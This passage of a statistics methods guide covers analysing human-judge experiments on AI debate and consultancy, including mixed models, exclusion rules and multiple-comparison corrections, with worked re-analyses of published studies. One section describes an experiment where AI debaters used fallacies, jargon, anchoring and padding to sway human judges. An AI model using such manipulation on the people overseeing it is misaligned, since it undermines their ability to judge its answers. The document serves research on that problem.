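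With five judges, it is often more honest to show each person's results and limit the claim to those five. With 20 to 30 judges who complete very different numbers of trials, a mixed model is the better default. Thompson and colleagues found that it had about 10 percentage points more power than the equally weighted t-test when cluster sizes varied widely, and about 2 points less when they were equal. A mixed model also makes it easier to adjust for other variables, such as a judge's experience. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* gives the difficulty of such adjustments as the main drawback of using one summary per cluster.

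### Manipulative rhetoric in Liu and colleagues' experiment

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 369 people each judged one debate, so no judge gave repeated answers. The small panel is the four detective stories.

Each of the four stories had one unmanipulated debate and sixteen manipulated ones, for a total of 68 debates. The manipulations were anchoring the argument to the opening facts, logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon and extra length. Each manipulation appeared in two versions on each side of every story. Within a story, Side A always spoke first and accused the same suspect.

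| Manipulated side | Judges | Share choosing Side A |
|---|---|---|
| Side A | 148 | 67% |
| Side B | 149 | 50% |
| Neither | 72 | 71% |

The reported shift of 8.6 points is half of the 17-point gap between the first two rows. It is not the difference from a debate without manipulation, since judges chose Side A slightly more often in those debates than when Side A manipulated. The last row has only 72 judges, so that difference may well be due to chance.

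Liu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression in which the manipulation counted as +1 on Side A, −1 on Side B and 0 when absent. The model has no term for the story, but the omission does little harm for this question. A story in which Side A has the better case raises the share choosing A in both of the first two rows, so its effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Judges who saw the same debate may have been swayed by the same phrase, which would make their judgments correlated, but each manipulated debate had fewer than five judges on average. Even with a correlation of 0.05 between judges of the same debate, the standard error would rise only from 2.9 to 3.1 points and the p-value from 0.002 to about 0.006.

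For these four stories, the evidence that manipulation shifted judgments is strong, but it applies to a selected set of debates. Liu and colleagues tried each manipulated debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model shifted towards the manipulated side and none shifted away.

The evidence about stories in general is weaker. Treating each story as one observation leaves four estimates of the effect, so a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way. If the true effect were the same in every story, the interval would typically run from about −1 to 18 points, and real differences between stories would widen it. A sign-flip test on four stories can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.125.

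Clustering the standard errors by story would not justify the general claim. In one simulation with four groups, *On the Use of Design-Based Simulations* (2026) found that cluster-robust tests rejected a true null hypothesis about 30% of the time, compared with 18% for tests that ignored the groups.

### Changes from the preregistered plan

Liu and colleagues list their departures from the preregistration in an appendix. Some could hardly affect the main result. They halved the bonus for a correct answer to $0.50 and replaced odds ratios with shifts in percentage points. They also split one hypothesis in two and dropped another, which compared people with language models. They paused recruitment three times instead of once to check data quality, but still collected the planned 400 responses.

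The most important change from the plan is a new exclusion rule. The plan was to exclude only people who failed a comprehension or attention check. The final analysis also excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute, and this rule accounts for 29 of the 31 exclusions.

The exclusion rule should have been in the plan, but a rough calculation suggests it is very unlikely to have created the finding. Of the 297 people analysed who saw a manipulated debate, 174 chose the manipulated side. The planned numbers imply that 23 of the 31 excluded people also saw one. If all 23 were included, the result would stay significant unless 20 or more of them had chosen the unmanipulated side.

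### Why speaking order is harder to judge

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, with a reported p-value below 0.001. This gap is much larger than the effect of manipulation, but the evidence that speaking order caused it is much weaker, because the truthful side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two. Liu and colleagues say this balance lets them estimate order effects without confounding. It separates speaking order from the manipulation, but not from differences between the stories.

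Accuracy by story is available for the 242 judges whose written explanations the team analysed:

| Story | Truthful side spoke | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% |

The average is 69% for the first pair and 40% for the second, a gap of 29 points. A randomisation test calculates how often a gap this large would arise if each story's accuracy were the same whichever side went first. There are six ways to choose which two stories have the truthful side first, and they give gaps of 29, 14, 8, −8, −14 and −29 points. Two of the six are at least as large as the observed gap in either direction, so p = 2/6, or 1/3. No result could have given a smaller two-sided p-value, because swapping the two pairs always gives a gap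 of the same size in the opposite direction. Adding judges would not lower this minimum, which is set by the number of stories.

The published p-value shows only that the accuracy gap between these two pairs of stories is too large to be explained by which people happened to judge them. It can't show that order caused the gap, even for these four stories, because no story appears in both orders.

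There is some evidence that the second pair was not simply harder. When the six language models judged the four unmanipulated debates, they were right in 5 of 12 attempts on the first pair and 8 of 12 on the second. But these are very few attempts, and the stories that are hard for language models may not be the ones that are hard for people.

Judges chose the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second (p = 0.004). Side A always spoke first and always accused one particular suspect, so the difference could reflect either a preference for first speakers or stronger cases against Side A's suspects.

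To test the effect of speaking order properly, the researchers would need to produce every debate in both orders, as they produced each manipulation on both sides, and randomly assign judges to the two orders. They could then compare the two orders within each story, so differences in difficulty between stories would not affect the comparison. Showing that the effect holds for detective stories in general would still require many more than four stories.

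## Deciding which comparisons to correct together

Few experiments stop at one test. With k conditions there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs to compare. If none of the conditions differ and the researchers test every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive rises quickly:

| Conditions | Pairs | At least one false positive, all pairs | Same number of independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
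| 2 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 12% | 14% |
| 4 | 6 | 20% | 26% |
| 5 | 10 | 29% | 40% |

For m independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive when no real differences exist is 1 − 0.95ᵐ. The chance is lower for pairwise comparisons between methods because the pairs share data. If judges happen to score well under debate by luck, debate may appear to beat two other methods at once, so the false positives are concentrated in fewer experiments.

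Outcomes, subgroups and time points multiply the number of tests again. Suppose the researchers in the twelve-judge study compare all three pairs of methods on accuracy and Brier scores, for all judges together and separately for those with and without AI experience. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 tests, and repeating the measurements a week later would make 36. If the 18 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 60%. The real chance is lower because the tests overlap, but the expected number of false positives is still 18 × 0.05 = 0.9.

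A family is a set of tests whose error rate researchers control together. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family, and corrections aim to keep it at 5%. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.017 for a family of three tests and about 0.003 for 18, so the choice of family can affect which results count as significant.

### Thirteen tests in one study

Statisticians disagree about how many comparisons a family should include, and some reject corrections altogether. To compare their positions, suppose the twelve-judge study has one main contrast, two secondary contrasts and ten exploratory ones. Each exploratory contrast tests debate against the model's answer alone in a different subset of judges or questions.

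| Test | Difference (points) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Main: debate minus model's answer alone | 10 | 0.07 |
| Secondary: debate minus consultancy | 12 | 0.035 |
| Secondary: consultancy minus model's answer alone | −2 | 0.70 |
| Exploratory: the main contrast on the 24 questions the model got wrong | 22 | 0.017 |
| Nine other exploratory tests | Various | All above 0.05 |

The main contrast has missed significance, but two other results look publishable.

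One position is that the researchers should correct all thirteen tests together. If none of the tested differences exists, thirteen independent tests would produce at least one false positive 49% of the time, and a reader who wants to trust the paper as a whole would want that figure to be 5%. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.05/13, or about 0.004, and none of the results meets it.

*Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem* (Frane, 2020) defends correction in general. If a medical treatment could win approval by beating a placebo on any one of five independent outcomes, a useless treatment would be approved about 23% of the time, even if the five tests were planned in advance. Frane thinks researchers who complain that correction reduces their power should collect a larger sample.

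But Frane doesn't recommend putting every test in a paper into one family, and doubts that any competent statistician would correct a main test for a set of descriptive follow-ups. In the twelve-judge study, putting the main contrast in a family of thirteen tests would cut its power from 52% to 19%. The researchers could avoid that loss by not looking at the subsets, but then they and their readers would learn less from the study.

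### Whether one claim needs one test

In *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, Rubin (2024) argues that researchers need to correct for multiple tests only when a significant result on any one of them would be enough to make their claim. For example, they would need a correction to claim that "debate improves accuracy, confidence or speed", because a false positive on any of the three tests would lead them to make that claim in error. The claim that "debate is more accurate than consultancy" depends on a single test with a 5% error rate, however many other tests appear in the same paper. On this view, the researchers can claim both that debate beat consultancy and that it helped on questions the model got wrong, without correcting for multiple tests.

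Rubin objects that researchers correct their tests and then interpret each one separately. In one of his examples, an experiment on study strategies used a significance threshold of 0.025 for each of two outcomes. Students' predictions of how much they would learn differed between strategies (p = 0.003), but the researchers dismissed the difference in actual learning (p = 0.048). Since they drew a separate conclusion about each outcome, Rubin thinks they dismissed the second result unnecessarily. He also cites a review of 109 psychology articles that used corrections. In all of them, the researchers interpreted each test individually.

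Part of Rubin's argument is wrong, namely the claim that a corrected set of tests can show only that at least one difference exists, not which. Frane had already called this a misconception in earlier critics' work, and the mathematics supports him. With thirteen tests at a threshold of 0.05/13, the chance of any false positive is at most 5% whichever differences are real, so researchers can name the ones that pass.

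Rubin is right that a test that stands alone needs no correction. The difficulty is deciding which tests stand alone. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) maintains that the error rate of an individual test stays at 5% even if the researcher ran other tests and didn't report them. For a test chosen in advance, that is the rate that matters. But if researchers run ten independent exploratory tests of differences that don't exist and put any significant result in the abstract, about 40% of the abstracts of such studies will contain a false claim, even though each test keeps its 5% error rate.

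### Reporting everything without correction

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman rejected all corrections in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He argued that reducing false positives this way means missing more discoveries, and that routine correction treats chance as the default explanation for everything researchers observe, even though nature is full of real relationships. He thought scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong. In *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* (1998), Thomas Perneger added that correction makes the meaning of a finding depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. He recommended that researchers describe which tests they performed and why, instead of correcting.

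This is good advice for the ten exploratory tests. Oversight research is looking for methods that help when the model is wrong, and Recchia and colleagues found a similar pattern. If the researchers dismissed the 22-point gain because its p-value was above 0.005, they might abandon their best lead. Frane rightly answers that a non-significant result doesn't oblige anyone to stop investigating, but people often behave as if it did.

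The advice works less well for headline claims, because it relies on readers seeing all thirteen results and many will read only the abstract. Correction also doesn't require believing that every result is due to chance. Frane points out that two true null hypotheses are enough to nearly double the familywise error rate.

### Shrinking the estimates instead

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, share Rothman's doubt that differences are ever exactly zero. They worry more about estimates that have the wrong sign or are much too large, and they propose fitting one multilevel model to all the groups. The model pulls each group's estimate towards the average, and pulls noisy estimates the furthest. In the simplest case,

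shrunken estimate = m + (d − m) × τ²/(τ² + SE²),

where d is the group's own estimate, m is the average across groups and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects.

The 22-point gain has a standard error of about 7.9 points. If the average gain is 10 points and true gains vary between subsets with a standard deviation of 5 points, the shrinkage formula reduces the estimate from 22 to about 13. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it reduces the estimate to about 17. Shrinkage gives a more believable figure for planning the next study than Bonferroni, which would leave the estimate at 22 and only require stronger evidence that it differs from zero.

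Gelman and colleagues tested the multilevel model by simulating a study of exam coaching in eight schools, where the true effects differed little. Ordinary comparisons between schools produced at least one significant difference in 47% of 1,000 simulated studies, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With the multilevel model, these figures were 5% and 89%. The model controlled the errors without any explicit correction, but it also produced far fewer significant differences.

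Shrinkage suits the exploratory tests but can't replace the decision about the main contrast, which isn't one of a group of similar effects. It also requires an estimate of τ, which is hard to get from three methods or two subgroups. The statistical model shouldn't treat the subsets as interchangeable if there was a good reason to expect larger gains when the AI model is wrong. In that case, researchers can include the AI model's correctness as a predictor, so that the estimates shrink towards the values predicted from it.

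Gelman and colleagues accept that correction can be reasonable when true effects are tiny. Their example is a study reporting that very attractive parents have more daughters (p = 0.015). They count 20 comparisons the data allowed, and correcting for them would lower the significance threshold to 0.0025.

### A rule based on the abstract

These positions differ less once each test is tied to what the researchers will say about it. A usable rule is to draft the sentence that will report the finding in the abstract before collecting data, leaving a blank wherever the results will decide the wording. Every test that could fill the blank belongs to the family of tests to correct together.

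For the thirteen tests, the researchers draft three sentences:

- "Debate ___ accuracy compared with the model's answer alone." Only the main contrast can fill this blank, so the threshold stays at 0.05. With p = 0.07, the study hasn't shown an improvement.
- "Among the secondary comparisons, ___ differed." Two tests could fill it, and 0.035 is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.025.
- "Debate helped most on ___." Ten tests could fill it, so the 22-point gain belongs in the paper as a lead for another study, along with the other nine results.

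The draft sentences have to match what the researchers would actually write. If they would lead with debate's win over consultancy whenever the main contrast failed, their headline claim is "Debate beats ___", and the two comparisons belong in the same family. Recording the draft in the preregistration lets readers see whether the researchers later switched the headline.

Some claims, such as "Debate improved both accuracy and calibration", require every test to succeed. The claim is false if either half is false, so requiring both tests to reach significance at 0.05 is strict enough without a correction. However, requiring both lowers power. If each test has 52% power and the two are independent, both will succeed only 27% of the time.

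Researchers can disagree about which comparisons belong in a family, the set that is corrected together. Frane describes this choice as somewhat subjective but not completely arbitrary, like choosing a sample size or the smallest effect worth detecting.

### Debate and prior beliefs in Rahman and colleagues' experiment

A published paper doesn't include its earlier drafts, so a reader has to infer from the abstract which comparisons to correct together. Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Judges decided whether a claim was true or false, spent three rounds with one AI consultant or two AI debaters, then decided again.

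| Judges | Method | Judgments | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The abstract reports a 10-point advantage for debate over consultancy and describes the improvement as most significant for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points. It also claims better calibration. Behind these sentences are 33 p-values for the human judges:

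| Comparison | p-values | Below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy, overall and by belief group | 3 | 2 |
| Change in accuracy under each method | 2 | 2 |
| Correlation between judgments and the truth | 1 | 1 |
| Patterns of changing from right to wrong or back | 5 | 4 |
| Changes in confidence | 6 | 4 |
| Share of judges who switched answers or moved towards the truth | 4 | 3 |
| Accuracy and switching, by initial confidence | 9 | 5 |
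| Regression models of prior belief | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 21 |

If debate and consultancy had identical effects, one or two significant results would be typical, so 21 is far more than chance would explain. However, all 21 results come from the same 896 judgments, so they are not independent evidence. For example, if fewer judges switch from right to wrong under debate, final accuracy will usually be higher too.

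Some of the p-values can't come from ordinary tests of the differences they are reported for. The caption of the accuracy chart gives p < 0.01 for the 1.3-point fall under consultancy, but the published breakdown implies that 85 judgments changed from right to wrong and 79 from wrong to right, which gives p ≈ 0.7. The caption also gives p < 0.01 for debate's 4.7-point advantage among sceptics, while the main text gives p = 0.2 and describes the difference as non-significant. Recalculating from the accuracies gives about 0.3.

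The two headline comparisons hold up better. Treating the judgments as independent gives p ≈ 0.001 for the overall advantage and p ≈ 0.0006 for the advantage among mainstream judges. The three regression models account for repeated answers from the same judge but not for repeated claims, and the accuracy comparisons appear to account for neither. With the spreads assumed for the twelve-judge study, the two p-values would rise to about 0.005 and 0.002. The main text doesn't mention a correction for multiple tests or a primary outcome fixed in advance.

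The choice of family now changes the result. Correcting for all 33 tests would set the threshold at 0.0015, and neither result would be significant after allowing for judges and claims. But only the tests of overall accuracy and calibration could have led to the conclusion "Debate beats consultancy." Correcting for those two sets the threshold at 0.025, which the overall advantage passes easily.

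A correction can't fix a more serious weakness in the comparison, which is that the debate judges were both selected and more practised. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for debate, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. Selection alone is unlikely to explain debate's whole 10-point advantage. If the 17 judges left out made a quarter of the consultancy judgments, their accuracy would have to be about 30%, well below chance, for selection to explain all of it. If it was 50%, accounting for selection would shrink the advantage to about 7 points, before any allowance for practice. Comparing the 51 judges' debates with their own earlier consultancies would remove the effect of selection but not of practice.

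### The 15.2-point advantage

Belief group was part of the design from the start, unlike a subgroup found by searching the data. Evidence for Action, a US health-research programme, argues in a methods note that researchers should often test subgroup differences directly, without correction, when theory makes a difference likely. That argument is most persuasive when theory also predicts the direction. Here, a larger benefit for sceptics would have been equally worth reporting, since debate might have helped them overcome their prior beliefs. Either of two tests could therefore have supported a claim that debate beats consultancy for one group of judges. Correcting for both gives a threshold of 0.025, which the mainstream result passes.

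The abstract's stronger suggestion is that debate has a larger advantage for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points). That claim needs a test of the difference, for which Rahman and colleagues' own regression gives p = 0.13. Even if the judgments are independent, the 95% interval for the sceptics' advantage runs from about −4 to 14 points, so we can't conclude that sceptics benefit less. Partial pooling leads to a similar conclusion. If the true advantage varied between belief groups with a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimates would shrink to about 13 and 7 points.

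The accuracies before and after also change what the 15.2 points mean. Debate raised accuracy by 6.9 points among mainstream judges and 7.0 among sceptics. The difference between the groups comes from consultancy, which lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised sceptics' by 5.0. When a consultant argued against a correct initial answer, mainstream judges kept that answer 39.5% of the time and sceptics 60.9%. This may mean that mainstream judges defer more to a lone expert, but the researchers could have highlighted many other cells of the same table, so this explanation is a hypothesis to test in another experiment.

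| Claim | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Debate beats consultancy overall | 10 points; p ≈ 0.005 after a rough allowance for judges and claims | Main finding, weakened by the selection and order of judges |
| Debate beats consultancy among mainstream judges | 15.2 points; p ≈ 0.002 after the same allowance | Secondary finding, with the same weakness |
| Debate beats consultancy among sceptics | 4.7 points; reported p = 0.2 | Not established |
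| Debate has a larger advantage for mainstream judges | Reported p = 0.13 | Exploratory |
| Debate improves calibration | Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335, with no test reported | Exploratory |
| Debate helps judges who start with low confidence | 76.7% against 56.4%; p = 0.02, one of three confidence bands | Exploratory |

A new experiment would need about 2,500 judgments to test the fourth claim with 80% power, assuming that the true gap between the groups is as large as the observed one and that the judgments are independent.

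## Applying a correction, with worked numbers

Once researchers have chosen a family of tests, they need a procedure that keeps the family's error rate at 5%, and the right one depends on the study's design. A study that compares every pair of methods can use a slightly less strict threshold than one with unrelated tests. A study that ranks its claims in advance may not need to tighten the threshold.

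### Holm in place of Bonferroni

The Bonferroni procedure compares each of m p-values with 0.05/m. Equivalently, it multiplies each p-value by m, up to a maximum of 1, and compares this adjusted p-value with 0.05. The procedure works however the tests are related, because the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

Holm's procedure starts in the same way but relaxes the threshold after each success:

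1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m. If it is below the threshold, compare the next with 0.05/(m − 1), then the next with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that misses its threshold. That result and all those with larger p-values are not significant.

The relaxed thresholds still keep the familywise error rate at or below 5%. Suppose three of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of them, at least three tests remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three true null hypotheses produces a p-value that small is at most 5%.

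Every result significant under Bonferroni is also significant under Holm, and Holm sometimes adds another. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions, which gives 15 pairs and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/15, or about 0.0033. Three pairs were significant under Bonferroni with paired tests, but only two with a mixed model, where the third pair had p = 0.0034. He calls the third result borderline because it depends on which of two defensible analyses the researcher uses. Holm's threshold for the third-smallest p-value is 0.05/13, or about 0.0038, so the third pair is significant in the mixed model too.

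According to the R Documentation page for *p.adjust*, a standard statistical function, there seems to be no reason to use plain Bonferroni. That is right if the researchers only want significance tests. But Bonferroni can leave more of the permitted error for secondary tests, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). It also makes matching confidence intervals easy to calculate.

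Hochberg's procedure uses the same thresholds as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value. Once a p-value meets its threshold, that result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. With p-values of 0.040 and 0.045, both results are significant under Hochberg, but neither is under Holm. The extra power depends on assumptions about how the tests are related, and the procedure can fail to control the family-wise error rate when they are negatively correlated. Holm is safer in the twelve-judge study because a lucky run of consultancy judgments would lower "debate minus consultancy" and raise "consultancy minus model's answer alone", which pushes the two comparisons towards a negative correlation.

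### Four kinds of manipulation, worked by hand

Liu and colleagues tested whether each of their four manipulations shifted judges on its own, and corrected the four p-values with the Holm method. This method multiplies the smallest p-value by 4, the next by 3, the third by 2, and the largest by 1. An adjusted p-value can't be lower than the one before it, so the last product is raised to equal the third adjusted value.

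| Manipulation | Shift (points) | p | Multiplier | Product | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 | 0.052 | 4 | 0.208 | 0.21 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | 0.105 | 3 | 0.315 | 0.32 |
| Logical fallacies | 7.1 | 0.201 | 2 | 0.402 | 0.40 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | 0.201 | 1 | 0.201 | 0.40 |

None of the four is significant, but the correction isn't to blame, since none was below 0.05 to begin with.

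Yet the pooled shift of 8.6 points was significant (p = 0.002). The two results are compatible because each manipulation has only about a quarter of the data, so its standard error is about twice as large (5.5 to 5.9 points, compared with 2.9 for the pooled estimate). If every manipulation truly shifted judgments by 8.6 points, the pooled test would have about 85% power. Each separate test would have about 33% power before correction and 16% at Holm's first threshold. About half of such studies would find no individual manipulation significant after correction.

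The test statistics show the same thing. Each measures how much including a manipulation improves the model's fit, and it must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. The four values, 3.76, 2.63, 1.64 and 1.63, all fall short but add up to 9.66. A single shift common to all four manipulations accounts for 9.31 of that, so almost all the evidence is for a shared effect and hardly any is for differences between the manipulations.

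The pooled result supports the claim that these manipulations, taken together, shifted judgments about these debates. It doesn't support singling out extra length, even though that manipulation had the largest estimated effect. Liu and colleagues had about 74 judges per manipulation. Detecting an 8.6-point shift for each manipulation with 80% power would take roughly 250, or 360 with a Bonferroni threshold for four tests.

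### All pairs, or several methods against one baseline

Tukey's procedure is for comparing every pair of methods. It calculates how large the gap between the best and worst methods would be by chance if all the methods were equally good, and a pair counts as different only if its gap is larger. With three methods and a large sample, a difference must be at least 2.34 standard errors to be significant, compared with 2.39 for Bonferroni and 1.96 without correction. If the true accuracies are 70% and 80% and judgments are independent, detecting the difference between one pair with 80% power takes 376 judgments per method with Tukey and 388 with Bonferroni.

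Mandujano Reyes points out that Tukey's guarantee is exact only for balanced designs with independent errors. Repeated judgments by the same people may not meet the independence condition. For the twelve-judge study, the Tukey threshold is approximately 2.7 standard errors. The largest observed difference, debate's 12-point lead over consultancy, is 2.4 standard errors, which is below that threshold.

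Shaffer's procedure achieves a similar gain in power without Tukey's assumptions, because some combinations of null hypotheses are impossible. If debate and consultancy differ, the model's answer alone can't be equal to both. Once the smallest of three p-values falls below 0.05/3, at most one of the other two null hypotheses can be true, so the researchers can test both at 0.05. Holm's procedure would require the second p-value to be below 0.025. With four methods and six pairs, Shaffer's thresholds are 0.05/6 for the first test, 0.05/3 for the next three, then 0.05/2 and 0.05.

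Researchers who only want to compare several methods with one baseline can use Dunnett's procedure, which accounts for the way a baseline score that is low by chance makes every method look better at once. For two methods and a baseline of equal size, it lowers the threshold only from 2.24 standard errors to 2.21. Leaving out unneeded comparisons lowers the threshold more. With four methods, collecting twice as many judgments under the baseline as under each method also reduces the variance of each contrast by about a tenth for the same total number of independent judgments.

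### Claims in a fixed order

A fixed-sequence procedure tests hypotheses in an order the researchers set in advance. Each test uses the full 0.05 threshold, but testing stops at the first nonsignificant result. No correction is necessary because a false positive can occur only if the first true null hypothesis in the sequence is rejected, which has a 5% chance.

The drawback is that after one test fails, no later result can count as significant. In the FDA's example, the first p-value is 0.59, so the second result doesn't count as significant even though its p-value is 0.001. In the twelve-judge study, starting with debate versus the model's answer alone (p = 0.07) would end the sequence immediately, while starting with debate versus consultancy (p = 0.035) would give one significant result. Researchers who chose the order after seeing the data could always put the smallest p-value first,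 which would be the same as not correcting at all.

Gatekeeping applies the same principle to groups of tests. With a serial gate, researchers examine the secondary tests only if all the primary tests are significant. They then correct the secondary tests among themselves with Holm or another suitable procedure. With a parallel gate, one significant primary test is enough. If two primary tests each have a threshold of 0.025 and one is significant, its 0.025 passes to the secondary group.

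The plan for the twelve-judge study treats the main contrast and the two secondary contrasts as separate families. Each family has an error rate of at most 5%, so the chance of at least one false positive among the three contrasts could be almost 10%. A serial gate would keep that chance at 5%, but the researchers could make no secondary claim unless the main contrast was significant. Since the main contrast has about 50% power even if debate truly adds 10 points, the gate would rule out any secondary claim about half of the time.

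### The false discovery rate for exploratory screens

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. To keep this rate at or below 5%, the researcher sorts the m p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/m, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on up to 0.05. The largest p-value that meets its threshold is significant, along with every smaller one, including any that missed their own thresholds.

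For the four manipulations, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. None of the p-values meets its threshold, so switching to a more lenient procedure would not have made any of these results significant. To get adjusted p-values, the researcher multiplies each p-value by m and divides by its rank, which gives 0.208, 0.210, 0.268 and 0.201. The researcher then works back from the last value, lowering any that is larger than the one after it, so all four become 0.201.

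Controlling the false discovery rate suits a team that screens twenty variations on debate to choose some for a larger study. If the team picks ten and one is useless, it wastes a little money on the follow-up. A strict familywise correction might have discarded several useful variations to avoid that one mistake. However, the false discovery rate is an average over repeated studies, so a particular list of ten may contain more than one false positive, or none.

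Benjamini-Hochberg is much less suitable for a single headline claim, because easy successes make the threshold more lenient for doubtful claims. Suppose a team makes nine comparisons that debate is certain to win, such as tests against unaided judges who cannot see the text, and four in which debate makes no difference. After the nine successes, the smallest of the four doubtful p-values must be below 0.0125 with Holm, but only below 0.05 × 10/13, or about 0.038, with Benjamini-Hochberg. If the tests are independent, Benjamini-Hochberg then has about a 15% chance of producing at least one false positive among the four. The false discovery rate stays below 5% because the nine real successes keep the expected share of false findings low, but this does not protect a reader who sees only the false claim in the abstract.

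Benjamini-Hochberg also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a suitable way, and comparisons between every pair of methods may not meet this assumption. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version works without it but is stricter.

### Outcomes that rise and fall together

Accuracy and Brier scores from the same judgments are strongly related, so a lucky sample tends to improve both. Bonferroni ignores this and can be too strict. Resampling procedures measure the relationship in the data. For debate against one baseline, with several outcomes per judge, the steps are:

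1. Calculate each judge's difference between the two methods on every outcome, and a t-statistic for each outcome.
2. Flip the signs of all of a judge's differences together, choosing at random which judges to flip.
3. Recalculate the t-statistics and record the largest, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat thousands of times. An outcome's adjusted p-value is the share of repetitions in which the recorded maximum is at least as large as that outcome's original t-statistic.

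Flipping all of a judge's outcomes together preserves the relationship between them. The Romano-Wolf procedure adds Holm's idea by removing each significant outcome and recalculating the maximum for the rest.

Accounting for the correlation between outcomes improves little on Bonferroni unless the correlation is high. For two outcomes, Bonferroni sets the significance threshold at 0.025. Fully accounting for the correlation raises it to only about 0.027 if the two test statistics correlate at 0.5, and to about 0.035 if they correlate at 0.9. The FDA warns that these methods usually need large samples, because their assumptions are hard to check in small ones.

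A very small panel can also make significance impossible after correction when the p-values come from sign-flip tests. With six judges, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031, which is above the Bonferroni threshold (and the first Holm threshold) for three tests. Reaching significance requires at least seven judges with three tests and at least eight with six tests.

### Why adjusted p-values tie

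Liu and colleagues' results show one way adjusted p-values can tie. The raw p-values for fallacies and jargon were almost equal, but Holm multiplied the smaller by 2 and the larger by 1. This would have given the larger one the lower adjusted value, so the rule that adjusted values can't fall raised it to match the other.

Chandrahas applied the Holm correction to all 36 pairs of nine language models. Three pairs of neighbours in the ranking, with gaps of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, all had an adjusted p-value of 0.065. The paper attributes the tie to a large adjusted value carrying forward to smaller raw p-values, but it carries forward to larger ones. The evidence for the three gaps may still differ in strength, so the raw p-values are worth publishing too.

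The other five pairs of neighbours all had an adjusted p-value of 0.0036, probably for a different reason. A test based on 9,999 random shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/10,000, and 36 times that is 0.0036. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible adjusted value would be about 0.07, so no pair could have been significant.

### Intervals that match the correction

An ordinary 95% interval can exclude zero when the corrected test is not significant. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), which compares a language model for time-series data with ten others, applies Holm to the ten main p-values but gives unadjusted intervals, as the paper clearly states. All ten differences remained significant after correction, so the intervals and tests agreed, but they could have disagreed if a result had been closer to the threshold.

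Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that, in 95% of repeated studies, all of them contain their true values. The simplest way to get them for m contrasts is to calculate each interval at a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/m, which is 98.3% for three. With twelve judges, this means extending the interval 2.82 standard errors each way instead of 2.20. If the researchers gave all three contrasts in the twelve-judge study equal weight, they would report:

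| Contrast | Estimate (points) | Ordinary 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate minus model's answer alone | 10 | −1 to 21 | −4 to 24 |
| Debate minus consultancy | 12 | 1 to 23 | −2 to 26 |
| Consultancy minus model's answer alone | −2 | −13 to 9 | −16 to 12 |

Debate's advantage over consultancy is statistically significant only without correction. The actual plan uses an uncorrected 95% interval for the main contrast and 97.5% intervals for the two secondary contrasts.

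These intervals match Bonferroni exactly. Intervals that match Holm are awkward to calculate and often show little more about a significant result than its direction. It is reasonable to report Holm-adjusted p-values with Bonferroni intervals and explain that an interval may occasionally include zero when Holm's test is significant. Tukey's and Dunnett's procedures have their own intervals, which use the same multiplier as the test.

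Liu and colleagues' interval for the extra-length manipulation runs from −0.8 to 22.3 points. A simultaneous interval for four tests would run from about −4 to 26.

### The cost in judgments

The table shows the sample size needed to detect an improvement from 70% to 80% with 80% power, using a Bonferroni correction for one, three or six contrasts. For example, researchers would have six contrasts if they compared all three pairs of methods in one session and again a week later. The sample size would then apply to each session.

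| Contrasts corrected together | Threshold | Judgments per method if independent | Judges for the twelve-judge design, with 60 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 291 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 388 | 48 |
| 6 | 0.0083 | 449 | 63 |

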